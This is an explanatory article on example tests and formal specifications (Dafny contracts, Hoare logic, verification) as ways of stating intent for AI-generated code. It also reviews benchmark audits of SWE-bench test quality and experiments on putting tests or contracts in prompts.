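# Formal specifications and example tests as statements of intent for AI-generated code

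## What are example tests and formal specifications?

A specification describes what a program must do. A person who asks a large language model for code usually writes the specification in ordinary English, and the model fills in whatever the English leaves open. Example tests and formal specifications are more exact, and a computer can check code against either. An *example test* gives one concrete input and its expected output. A *formal specification* states in logic which outputs are acceptable for each valid input. Both can record the person's *intent*, which is what the person wants the code to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

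A small task shows how they differ. A person asks for a function that takes a sorted array of integers and a number k, and returns the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or -1 if k is absent. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to explain how specifications go wrong. The natural algorithm is binary search, which repeatedly looks at the middle element and discards the half of the array that cannot hold the answer. Programmers often get it wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that Jon Bentley set binary search as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs, and about 90% of them still had bugs in their code after half an hour of testing and fixing. A 1988 study found correct code in only 5 of 20 textbooks.

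### One request, written two ways

As example tests, the request might look like this:

```
Leftmost([10, 20, 20, 20, 30], 20) == 1
Leftmost([10, 20, 20, 20, 30], 24) == -1
```

Almost anyone can read these two lines. The number 20 occurs at positions 1, 2 and 3, so the first test distinguishes the leftmost match from the other two. The second test covers a k that is not in the array. Neither test covers an empty array or a k smaller than every element. Both human readers and models have to generalise from these two examples.

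The formal version takes more writing. Here it is in Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, together with code that fulfils it:

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures pos == -1 || 0 <= pos < a.Length
  ensures pos == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> a[pos] == k
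  ensures pos != -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < pos ==> a[i] != k
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < k
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] >= k
  {
    var mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if a[mid] < k { lo := mid + 1; } else { hi := mid; }
  }
  if lo < a.Length && a[lo] == k { return lo; }
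  return -1;
}
```

The first line gives the method's name, its two inputs and its one output, `pos`. The next line, marked `requires`, is the *precondition*, which must be true of the input before the code runs. The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the line means that for all positions i and j in the array, if i comes before j, then the element at i is at most the element at j. The array must therefore be sorted, but it can contain repeated elements.

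The four `ensures` lines make up the *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output, given the input, when the code ends. The first requires the answer to be -1 or a valid position in the array. The second requires that k occur nowhere in the array if the answer is -1. The third requires k to be at the position returned. The fourth rules out any earlier k, and is the only line that expresses "leftmost" from the English request.

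For the array in the first test and k = 20, these lines leave exactly one acceptable answer. The second line excludes -1, the third excludes positions 0 and 4, and the fourth excludes 2 and 3. The specification therefore implies the test and a similar fact for every other sorted array.

The code keeps two bounds, `lo` and `hi`, around the part of the array still to be searched. On the first test they start at 0 and 5. The middle element, at position 2, is 20, which is not less than k, so `hi` drops to 2, and on the next pass it drops to 1. The middle element is then 10, which is less than k, so `lo` rises to 1. The bounds now meet, and the method returns 1.

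The loop contains three *invariants*, which are conditions that must hold on every pass: the bounds stay in order and inside the array, everything before `lo` is less than k, and everything from `hi` onwards is at least k. Programmers also attach invariants to objects, where the condition must hold between calls, such as a stored list staying sorted.

The preconditions, postconditions and invariants attached to a piece of code are its *contract*. The official Dafny guide explains pre- and postconditions as a division of duties. The caller must make the precondition true and may then rely on the postcondition. Whoever writes the body may assume the precondition and must ensure the postcondition. The loop invariants fall outside this division because they describe how this particular algorithm works. A left-to-right search of the array would satisfy the same `requires` and `ensures` lines with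 different invariants. *AxDafny* (2026) accordingly treats a model's work in Dafny as two jobs, writing the executable program and writing the annotations that let the proof succeed.

### From a contract to a proof

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation for the claim that a program meets its contract. In its usual modern form, a *Hoare triple* is written {P} S {Q} and means that if condition P holds before program S runs, then condition Q holds when S finishes. (Hoare put the braces around the program.) In the listing above, P is the `requires` line, S is the body, and Q is the four `ensures` lines joined by "and".

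Hoare's triples guarantee a result only if the program successfully terminates, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. Logicians call this conditional guarantee partial correctness. Dafny checks total correctness, so it must also prove that each loop ends, which it does by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. In the listing, that quantity is `hi - lo`, which Dafny infers automatically.

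A *verifier* is a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification for all valid inputs. Dafny users don't have to write that proof out step by step. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains that Dafny takes a program S and a postcondition Q and computes the *weakest precondition*, wp(S, Q), the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees S will end with Q true.

For an assignment the computation is plain substitution. Suppose "every element before `lo` is less than k" has to hold after `lo := mid + 1`. Then "every element before `mid + 1` is less than k" has to hold just ahead of it. Working backwards in this way, statement by statement, carries the postcondition to the top of the method and leaves a formula of the form

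P ⟹ wp(S, Q)

which verification researchers call a verification condition. The formula contains no program any more, only integers, arrays and logical connectives.

Dafny passes the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, usually Z3, which tries to determine whether any values can make a formula true. The solver receives the negation of the verification condition, so it in effect searches for a sorted array and a k on which the method would break its postcondition. If it proves that no such values exist, the method is correct for every valid input. If it finds some, Dafny can sometimes report them as a counterexample. The solver may also fail to reach an answer. A failed verification can therefore mean that the code and specification disagree or only that the solver needs more help, and the Dafny guide says it can be difficult to tell which.

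Loops get in the way of the backward computation. Nobody knows in advance how many passes a loop will make, so the tool would have to carry the postcondition back through one pass, through two, through three, and so on without end. An invariant replaces that endless series with a fixed set of checks, which Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, set out for a loop like this one:

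1. The invariant holds on entry. At the start `lo` is 0 and `hi` is the length of the array. No elements lie before `lo` or from `hi` onwards, so there is nothing that could violate the second and third invariants.
2. Each pass maintains it. Assume the invariants and `lo < hi`. If the middle element is less than k, then, because the array is sorted, so is everything before it, and `lo` can safely move past it. Otherwise everything from the middle onwards is at least k, and `hi` can safely move down to it.
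3. When the loop is over, it implies the postcondition. The condition `lo < hi` is now false, so the bounds have met. Everything before the meeting point is less than k and everything from there on is at least k. If k stands at the meeting point, that is its leftmost position. If not, k is nowhere in the array.

This is proof by induction, with the invariant as the induction hypothesis. After the loop, the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false, so verification fails without them even when the code is correct. *DafnyBench* (2024) shows the same binary search with and without its two invariants. Dafny accepts the first version and rejects the second, although their executable lines are identical.

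Finding an invariant takes some skill. *Loop invariants* (2012) derives the one for binary search from the postcondition by replacing the fixed ends of the array with variables that the loop can change. If an invariant is false, it fails the first or second check and Dafny reports an error. Someone who wants to know whether the verified method does what they meant can therefore skip the invariants and read the `requires` and `ensures` lines.

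Dafny is a *verification-aware language*, a programming language with specifications and a verifier built in. Its compiler translates verified programs into ordinary languages, including C#, Java, Go and Python (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Verus brings the same style to Rust, a language for low-level systems code. It also relies on Z3, and the compiled program contains none of its specifications. Lean is an interactive theorem prover that mathematicians also use. The user has to construct the proof explicitly, usually with short commands called tactics, and a small trusted kernel checks the result.

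*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides contracts with the same meaning for 77 textbook algorithms in all three systems. A contract can therefore be translated from one system to another, although the work of proving differs a good deal between them.

*Verified code generation*, which some researchers shorten to "vericoding", means having a model write code together with a proof that the verifier accepts. Definitions differ on who writes the specification. Zhao and colleagues give the model a specification, while Agarwal and colleagues use a definition in which the model also derives the specification from the informal request. If the model writes the specification, the person has less to do at the start but more to check at the end.

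### Three ways to check code

A contract can be useful without a proof. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) separates what the code should do from how to check that it does, and distinguishes testing, runtime checks and proof as ways of checking.

Testing means running the code on finitely many inputs. If `Leftmost` passes the two tests above, it is right on those two inputs, but this doesn't prove that it is right on any others. There are more than 10^46 sorted arrays of just five 32-bit integers, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them and must rely on choosing inputs where mistakes are likely.

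A *property-based test* extends this method. The tester writes a general property, often much like a postcondition, and a tool checks it on many automatically generated inputs. These inputs are still a finite sample, so they can miss bugs. By Dasdan's account, the binary search in Java's standard library had an integer overflow bug for nine years. The code added the two bounds together to find the middle, and the sum could exceed the largest 32-bit integer. This can only happen in an array of more than about a billion elements, which few testers would think to build.

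A *runtime check* evaluates a contract on actual values while the program runs. It covers the inputs the program receives, including ones no tester imagined, and catches violations of the conditions it evaluates as those violations happen. It guarantees nothing about future runs, and it reveals faults during use instead of before release. Checks also take time. Confirming that 200,000 elements are in order takes far longer than the 18 or so passes that binary search needs to find k among them.

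A proof covers all valid inputs before the program has run. For `Leftmost`, it guarantees that on any sorted array and any k, the method ends and its answer satisfies all four `ensures` lines. It guarantees nothing for unsorted arrays. The guarantee also depends on the tools being correct. Nezamabadi and colleagues cite earlier work that found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. In response, they built versions of both for part of the language, with machine-checked proofs that these versions are correct.

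The logic must also match the machine. Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit, so the overflow that affected Java cannot occur in the listing. To get a guarantee for 32-bit integers, Dasdan had to add an explicit assertion about the midpoint for Dafny to prove. Hoare made the general point in 1969 that people could place great reliance on a program's results once the program, its compiler and the hardware had all been established as correct.

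### Too weak and too strong

Example tests and specifications can both fail to match the intent in two ways. They are *too weak* if they accept wrong behaviour and *too strong* if they reject correct behaviour.

Agarwal and colleagues formalize intent as a relation, the set R of all pairs (x, y) in which x is a valid input and y is an acceptable output for it. A specification also defines a set of pairs, F. The specification is too weak if F contains a pair that is not in R, too strong if F lacks a pair that is in R, and faithful if F = R. A test suite can be described the same way, except that it puts no condition on inputs outside its short list.

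The two example tests above are far too weak. A function can pass both without reading the array if it returns 1 when k is 20 and -1 otherwise.

It is also easy to write a test that is too strong when the intent allows several answers. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) includes a binary search that may return any position where the target value occurs. Searching for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6, 8] can return 1 or 2, and the accompanying test accepts both. A test that accepted only 1 would reject correct programs.

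Specifications go wrong in the same ways. Without its last `ensures` line, the contract for `Leftmost` would accept position 3 for k = 20, and a contract that did not allow the answer -1 would reject a correct program whenever k is absent. In the extreme case, a verification is *vacuous*, meaning that it succeeds although the specification requires nothing of substance from the code. For example, if the whole postcondition is `ensures true`, any method body that terminates and avoids runtime errors verifies.

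Researchers measure how weak a test suite or specification is by planting errors and counting how many it catches. A *mutant* is a copy of a program, or of a correct output, with a small deliberate change. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the test suite or specification rejects.

The literature often calls these properties "soundness" and "completeness", but papers disagree on which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too weak and complete if it is not too strong. Lahiri reverses the terms, so a sound specification does not reject valid implementations, and a complete one rejects incorrect ones. A high "soundness" score can therefore mean either that specifications are not too weak or that they are not too strong, depending on the paper.

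### From Hoare logic to code-writing models

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the logic of programs to three papers: Alan Turing's on checking a large routine (1949), Robert Floyd's on assigning meanings to programs (1967), and Hoare's (1969). Hoare described his approach as essentially Floyd's, applied to program text instead of flowcharts. His paper also dryly describes testing as trying out a reasonably wide variety of cases and, once they seem to work, believing that the program always will. Hoare expected proof to prevail eventually because the consequences of errors are so serious, but he thought it would first need far more powerful techniques.

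Bertrand Meyer brought contracts to working programmers in the 1980s by building preconditions, postconditions and class invariants into the programming language Eiffel, under the name "design by contract". An Eiffel program could check its contracts as it ran, without requiring a proof. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) traces Dafny's contracts to Meyer's tradition and its proofs to Floyd and Hoare.

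Dafny dates from 2010. Leino explained in *Dafny* that full verification of what a program computes had traditionally been done with pen and paper or an interactive proof assistant, while automatic solvers handled only more limited checks. Dafny was part of a shift toward using automatic solvers for full verification. Industrial use followed in a narrow range of critical software. For example, Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny, and according to *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, that engine now handles a billion calls per second.

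Interest in specifications widened again when models began to write code. Lahiri traces the need for them to the first neural code generators, such as OpenAI's Codex in 2021, whose code could look plausible but not do what the user meant. Developers then still reviewed each suggestion before accepting it. Coding agents now write, test and debug whole features, and many people accept the result after reading little or none of it. Lahiri argues that in this situation formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that code matches intent.

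That is a case for a research programme, and "only" is a strong word. But the economics of formal verification have changed in a way Hoare did not forecast, because models can now attempt both to write the specification and to construct the proof. Tan identifies these two tasks as the bottlenecks that have confined formal verification to areas such as kernels, compilers and cryptography.

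## What does each leave undecided about intent?

If intent is a relation between inputs and acceptable outputs, tests show which outputs are acceptable for only a few inputs, while a specification constrains the outputs for every valid input but may still allow some that weren't intended.

The difference can be counted in a small case. A function that takes an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, and returns a single bit can be written as a table of 256 bits, so there are 2^256 such functions. Twenty tests on different inputs fix 20 entries in the table and leave 236 open, so 2^236 functions, about 10^71, pass all twenty. Each further test on a new input halves that number, so it takes all 256 tests to narrow it to one function.

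Suppose the person wants the output to be 1 exactly when the input is a power of two. One line of logic is enough:

output = 1 ⟺ input is a power of two

Exactly one function satisfies the specification that the output is 1 if and only if the input is a power of two. If the author writes a one-way arrow by mistake, the specification requires only that powers of two give 1. It then constrains just eight of the 256 inputs (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128) and leaves 2^248 possible functions, including one that returns 1 for everything. That is 4,096 times as many as the twenty tests leave, so a statement about all inputs can be looser than a short list of examples.

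### Why ordinary code helps

Almost all of those 10^71 functions are patternless tables that no programmer would write. A model trained on human code is much more likely to produce functions with a short, familiar description, and the English request narrows the choice further. Tests work well when there are few plausible candidates. If a wrong candidate differs from the intended function on half of the 256 inputs, its chance of passing twenty randomly chosen tests is less than one in a million.

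A candidate that is wrong on a single input passes the same twenty tests 92% of the time, and a competent model's mistakes are mostly of this kind. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give the general formula. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, the probability that it passes k randomly drawn tests is

(1 − ε)^k

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 tests on random inputs will all pass about 90% of the time. People who write tests by hand don't draw inputs at random, and they are better than this at catching bugs they have thought of.

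The preference for ordinary code also settles details that nobody wrote down. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that demand more than the task description does. In four tasks that human reviewers had cleared, the tests required a particular choice that the description left open, such as a fixed order for a list without duplicates. Nearly all the top coding agents passed anyway, apparently because they made the same choice as the test's author. (Some may have remembered the original fix from training.)

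This help fails when the person wants something unusual, because the model writes the usual thing instead. It also fails when the usual code has a common bug, such as the midpoint calculation that overflowed in Java's binary search.

### One request with two readings

Lahiri gives an example of the first problem. A person asks a model to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Models typically write the first version:

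```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

If the person wanted the second, one test is enough to show that this code is wrong:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

A test on [1, 2, 3] fits both readings, so it doesn't show which one is intended. A function that sorts its answer would also pass the test above, because [1, 3, 4] is in both ascending order and the order of the original list. The input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1] with the answer [3, 4, 1] would rule out sorting too.

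A postcondition can settle the reading for every list at once. Lahiri's amounts to this:

```python
for x in result:
    assert numbers.count(x) == 1
for x in numbers:
    assert numbers.count(x) > 1 or x in result
```

The first loop excludes every number that occurs more than once in the input, and the second requires every number that occurs exactly once. Together they reject the model's usual code on any list with a repeat. They don't constrain order, so [4, 3, 1] is acceptable for the original list. So is [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither loop limits how often a number may appear in the result. Someone who asks for duplicates to be removed would probably not want that output. The test rules out both outputs, but only for one list.

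### One request with several right answers

Tests have the opposite fault when the person would be happy with more than one answer. Suppose a function has to put tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. A team must compile a program and document it before releasing it, but it doesn't matter which of the first two comes first. A typical test looks like this:

```python
tasks = ["compile", "document", "release"]
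before = [("compile", "release"), ("document", "release")]
assert plan(tasks, before) == ["compile", "document", "release"]
```

A correct function that puts "document" first fails. The specification needs a precondition that the dependencies contain no cycle, and a postcondition with two parts:

1. The result contains each task exactly once.
2. For every pair (a, b) in `before`, a comes earlier than b in the result.

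Both orders satisfy it. The tester could list both as acceptable, but ten tasks with no dependencies have 3,628,800 valid orders. A better test would check the two conditions on whatever list the code returns, which amounts to writing a postcondition and evaluating it on one input.

When a specification allows several outputs, the person may have meant to allow them all, as here, or the author may have forgotten something, as with the repeated 1 above. The logic looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the intent can tell which it is.

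### What examples do better

Examples are easier for that person to judge. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which a model's candidate programs disagree and asks the user about them. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, the tool might show the user this:

```python
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]
```

A user who wants each shared element once answers "no", and TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The user doesn't need to know the terms "set" and "multiset", and may not have noticed there was a choice until they saw the example.

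Writing the specification instead requires a general rule for what counts as correct output. For sorting, the rule is short. The output must be in order and contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Many everyday tasks have no rule that anybody could write down quickly. For example, someone who needs long place names shortened to fit on a map can tell at a glance whether an abbreviation is good, but would struggle to define a good abbreviation for every name. Twenty approved examples would give a model a fair idea of what they want.

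Lahiri sets out a range of four levels, two of which are tests and full specifications. The table shows these levels for the second reading of "remove duplicates".

| Level | What the person writes | How a computer uses it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | [3, 2, 4, 2, 1] gives [3, 4, 1] | Runs the code on that input | Every other input |
| Code contracts | The two loops of assertions above | Evaluates them whenever the code runs | Anything the assertions omit, and inputs that have not come up |
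| Logical contracts | The same conditions in Dafny or Verus, for all lists | Proves them before the code runs | Anything the conditions omit |
| Domain-specific languages | A request in a special-purpose notation, such as a query for all numbers whose count is 1 | Generates the code from it | Only what the notation does not express |

Tests and code contracts work in any mainstream language. Logical contracts need a verifier because they can use "for all" and "there exists" over unlimited ranges, as well as variables that exist only for the proof. A domain-specific language covers one narrow kind of task so fully that a tool can produce correct code from a description in that language alone.

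Lahiri treats the levels as complementary. For example, tests can expose a mistake in a postcondition, and a postcondition can guide the search for invariants. The levels range from partial to complete descriptions, but a more complete description isn't necessarily more accurate, because it commits the person to more claims, any of which may be wrong.

### How often tests accept wrong code

Audits of coding benchmarks are the best evidence on how often tests misstate intent, because thousands of programs have run against the same tests. An early audit, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), generated about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with a median of seven tests each. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%.

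Those models are long obsolete, but the faults show what tests can miss. One program had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order, yet it passed every original test. Eighteen of the benchmark's reference solutions (11%) were also faulty, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. Liu and colleagues also had to write preconditions for 83 of the tasks, because a list of tests doesn't define which other inputs are valid.

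Later audits concern SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix grade its change to the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported in August 2024 that many of these tests were overly specific or even unrelated to the problem. OpenAI therefore hired software developers to review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

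Programmers wrote these tests to confirm a single fix, not to instruct a model, and the agent never sees them. The error rates below therefore don't apply directly to tests in a prompt, but they do show what happens when experienced programmers write tests in the normal course of their work.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from that fix on some input.

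A patch can differ without being wrong. The team inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

Estimates of how many tasks have weak tests depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors check. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. It illustrates the problem with another SWE-bench task, in which a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in x and y. The original test only covered data missing from both at once, so it accepted a patch that raised an error when data was missing only from x.

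Nine months later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the same 500 tasks. A model wrote mutants, which are plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Of 100 rejected patches that the team examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others, and a preference for ordinary code does little to prevent such near misses.

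*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of Verified tasks. A model then searched for inputs on which Opus's patches behaved differently from the developers', and the share fell to 58.2% after excluding patches with such inputs. Nearly a third of the passing patches therefore differed from the developers' patches, close to the 29.6% that Wang and colleagues had found with much older agents.

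Ma and colleagues count every such difference as an error, which is too harsh when the problem description allows several behaviours. The task-ordering test has the same flaw, except that it compares code against a single expected output instead of the developers' patch. If Wang and colleagues' proportion still held, about 9% of Opus 4.8's passing patches would certainly be wrong. This is a rough guess because newer agents may make different kinds of errors.

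Some of what people want appears in neither tests nor specifications of behaviour. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the 32% of original human patches they also rejected. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and those would have met even a perfect functional specification.

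### How often tests reject right code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description.

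One task asked that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution with any other name failed. Another task's description covered only one of three bugs that the developers had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model had solved them inconsistently. They are not a random sample, so the 59.4% share of faulty tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty by the audit's count.

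OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Reviewers identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while an automated pipeline put the figure at 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements the tests enforced, and misleading descriptions.

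The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and found instead that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The difference in methods probably explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI's first filter used records of failed attempts, which are a good place to find correct code that tests rejected but don't include incorrect code that passed.

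Aggarwal and Hu provide the broadest estimate of how often tests are too strict. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's tests, and flagged the task if both answered no. On tasks whose tests were already known to be overly strict or sound, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. In one flagged task, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The task description called only for fixing the crash, but the test passed only if the code returned exactly "0-0-0".

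To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. Some of these are surely wrong, because weaker tests also let more wrong code through. When they forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected missed a related case. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct.

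METR's maintainers found that tests rejected valid patches much less often. They looked at failed patches for 27 problems and judged that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one. The true rate could be as high as 19% because the sample is so small. The maintainers also judged whether a patch was good enough to merge, which is a stricter standard than whether it fixes the problem.

Fixing a test that is too loose tends to make it too strict, and vice versa. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks until the team corrected them. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepts any absolute file path that contains the name "pylint", including wrong ones. When several outputs are acceptable, the test's author has to decide which ones the test will accept, and needs a general rule if there are more than a handful.

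## Do contracts or examples in the prompt lead to better code?

Putting tests or a contract in the prompt can help a model write ordinary code, even if nobody runs the tests or proves the contract. The experiments so far suggest that either one helps when it adds information missing from the description, and does little otherwise. Examples add 7 to 10 percentage points on one set of short Python tasks, but less than 5 on two other benchmarks. Correct contracts add about 10 points on real bug reports, but contracts that a model writes for itself add almost nothing. Nobody appears to have compared examples with correct formal contracts on the same tasks, so any comparison has to rely on separate experiments.

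Suppose the description is "return the median of a list of integers". A list with an even number of elements has two middle values, and conventions differ on what to return. One example settles it:

```python
median([9, 1, 5, 3]) == 3
```

The middle values are 3 and 5, so this person wants the lower one. The line also shows the function's name and that the input may be out of order. It doesn't show what should happen with an empty list. A contract can cover both points with general rules:

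```
requires len(numbers) > 0
ensures  result == sorted(numbers)[(len(numbers) - 1) // 2]
```

### What examples add to a description

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, gave five open models 710 tasks, with four versions of each prompt. One contained only the description. The others added example inputs with correct outputs, the same inputs with wrong outputs, or the inputs alone. Liang and colleagues then scored each program on inputs that the prompt hadn't shown. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of the five:

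| Tasks | Description alone | Plus inputs only | Plus correct examples | Plus wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (378 short Python tasks) | 70.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval+ (157 short Python tasks) | 89.6% | 91.1% | 94.3% | 64.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (175 competition problems) | 53.1% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 43.4% |

On MBPP+, correct examples raised all five models' scores by 7.4 to 9.9 points. The inputs alone account for 2.4 to 4.0 points of the gain, presumably because they show the format, and the outputs account for the rest. On HumanEval+, only Qwen3.8 clearly benefited from the outputs, and on LiveCodeBench no model clearly benefited from examples. Examples add less information to competition problems, which spell out the input format, the limits and the required answer, than to MBPP descriptions, which are typically a single sentence.

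Wrong examples lower scores more than correct examples raise them. On MBPP+, Qwen3.8 scored 23.5 points lower with wrong examples than with no examples, even though the prompt still included a correct description. However, Liang and colleagues changed nearly all the example outputs, so one mistake among several correct examples might do less damage.

It seems to matter little which examples go in the prompt, and a test that would catch a mistake doesn't necessarily help a model avoid it. For 180 tasks, Liang and colleagues picked two sets of three tests, one good at catching faulty programs and one poor at it. The good sets caught 92.3% of a separate collection of faulty programs, and the poor sets caught 62.0%. When used in prompts, they led to almost equally good code, with differences between -0.6 and +1.1 points. The uncertainty leaves room for a benefit of up to 5 points from the good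 sets.

Older results on examples are mixed. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025), four models, including Llama 3.1, wrote more correct code with the examples removed than with extra ones added, while DeepSeek benefited from the extra ones. Both prompting methods in *StoryCoder* (2026) performed worse without examples.

Much of the early enthusiasm for "test-driven" prompting also comes from experiments that both showed tests to a model and ran them. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) cites several such studies, including Mathews and Nagappan's 2024 work, in which models received failures on public tests as feedback and did significantly better than with a single attempt. Some of that improvement comes from checking and retrying, which Liang and colleagues' experiment leaves out.

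### Rules in words and rules in examples

Examples may improve a model's code without the model inferring the rule behind them. To test this, Liang and colleagues wrote 20 kinds of task whose descriptions allow two readings, including the median task and "remove duplicates from a list". For each task, they kept the description and the three example inputs fixed and changed the outputs to fit one reading or the other. A model "switched" if the programs it wrote for both readings were correct on new inputs.

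Given three examples, Qwen3.8 switched readings on 65.8% of 120 instances and Qwen3.6-27B on 60.6%. The three smaller models did so on 11.1% to 24.2%. When the prompt instead stated the rule in a sentence, both 27B models implemented both readings every time, so they could write the code but didn't reliably infer the rule from the examples.

Most failures occurred when the person intended the less usual reading, probably because the models tend to write ordinary code. With the description alone, Qwen3.8 followed the more usual reading 81.4% of the time and the less usual one 14.7%. Adding examples of the less usual reading raised its share to 70.3%, so the model still failed to produce what the person wanted in about three cases in ten.

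The one-sentence rules are in effect postconditions in English, and here they clearly beat examples. This result deserves some caution because three examples never fully determine a rule, whereas the sentence does. Liang and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which a model might use to compare candidate rules against the examples. Stronger models with reasoning on would probably do better, but nobody has tested them this way.

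A prompt can also contain examples without a description. Researchers call this programming by example, and its best-known product is FlashFill, which fills in Microsoft Excel columns from a few examples. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) found that the models of the time were poor at it without special training. After fine-tuning on synthetic problems, a 33-billion-parameter model solved 82% of a set of text-editing tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill.

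That model almost never wrote a correct program on its first try and needed tens or hundreds of attempts. Li and Ellis used the examples both to prompt the model and to discard its wrong programs. The skill was also narrow, as a smaller model's accuracy fell from 76% to 59% when it was trained on problems from an easier collection than the test problems.

### Contracts that models write for themselves

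*Better Specifications, Better Code* (Gidey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model writes better code if it first writes a contract. The study used 1,007 competition problems and five open models. Each model solved the problems from the description alone, and then from the description plus a contract it had written itself. The contracts contained preconditions, postconditions and invariants, each written as a code-like expression with an English explanation.

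All five models improved, but only slightly. Qwen3.5-27B went from 198 solved problems to 199, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which gained the most, went from 147 to 157. Gains this small could be luck, because changing the contracts can shift dozens of results in both directions. When Gidey and colleagues later repaired some of DeepSeek's contracts, 32 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. The improvement across all five models is better evidence of a real, though small, effect.

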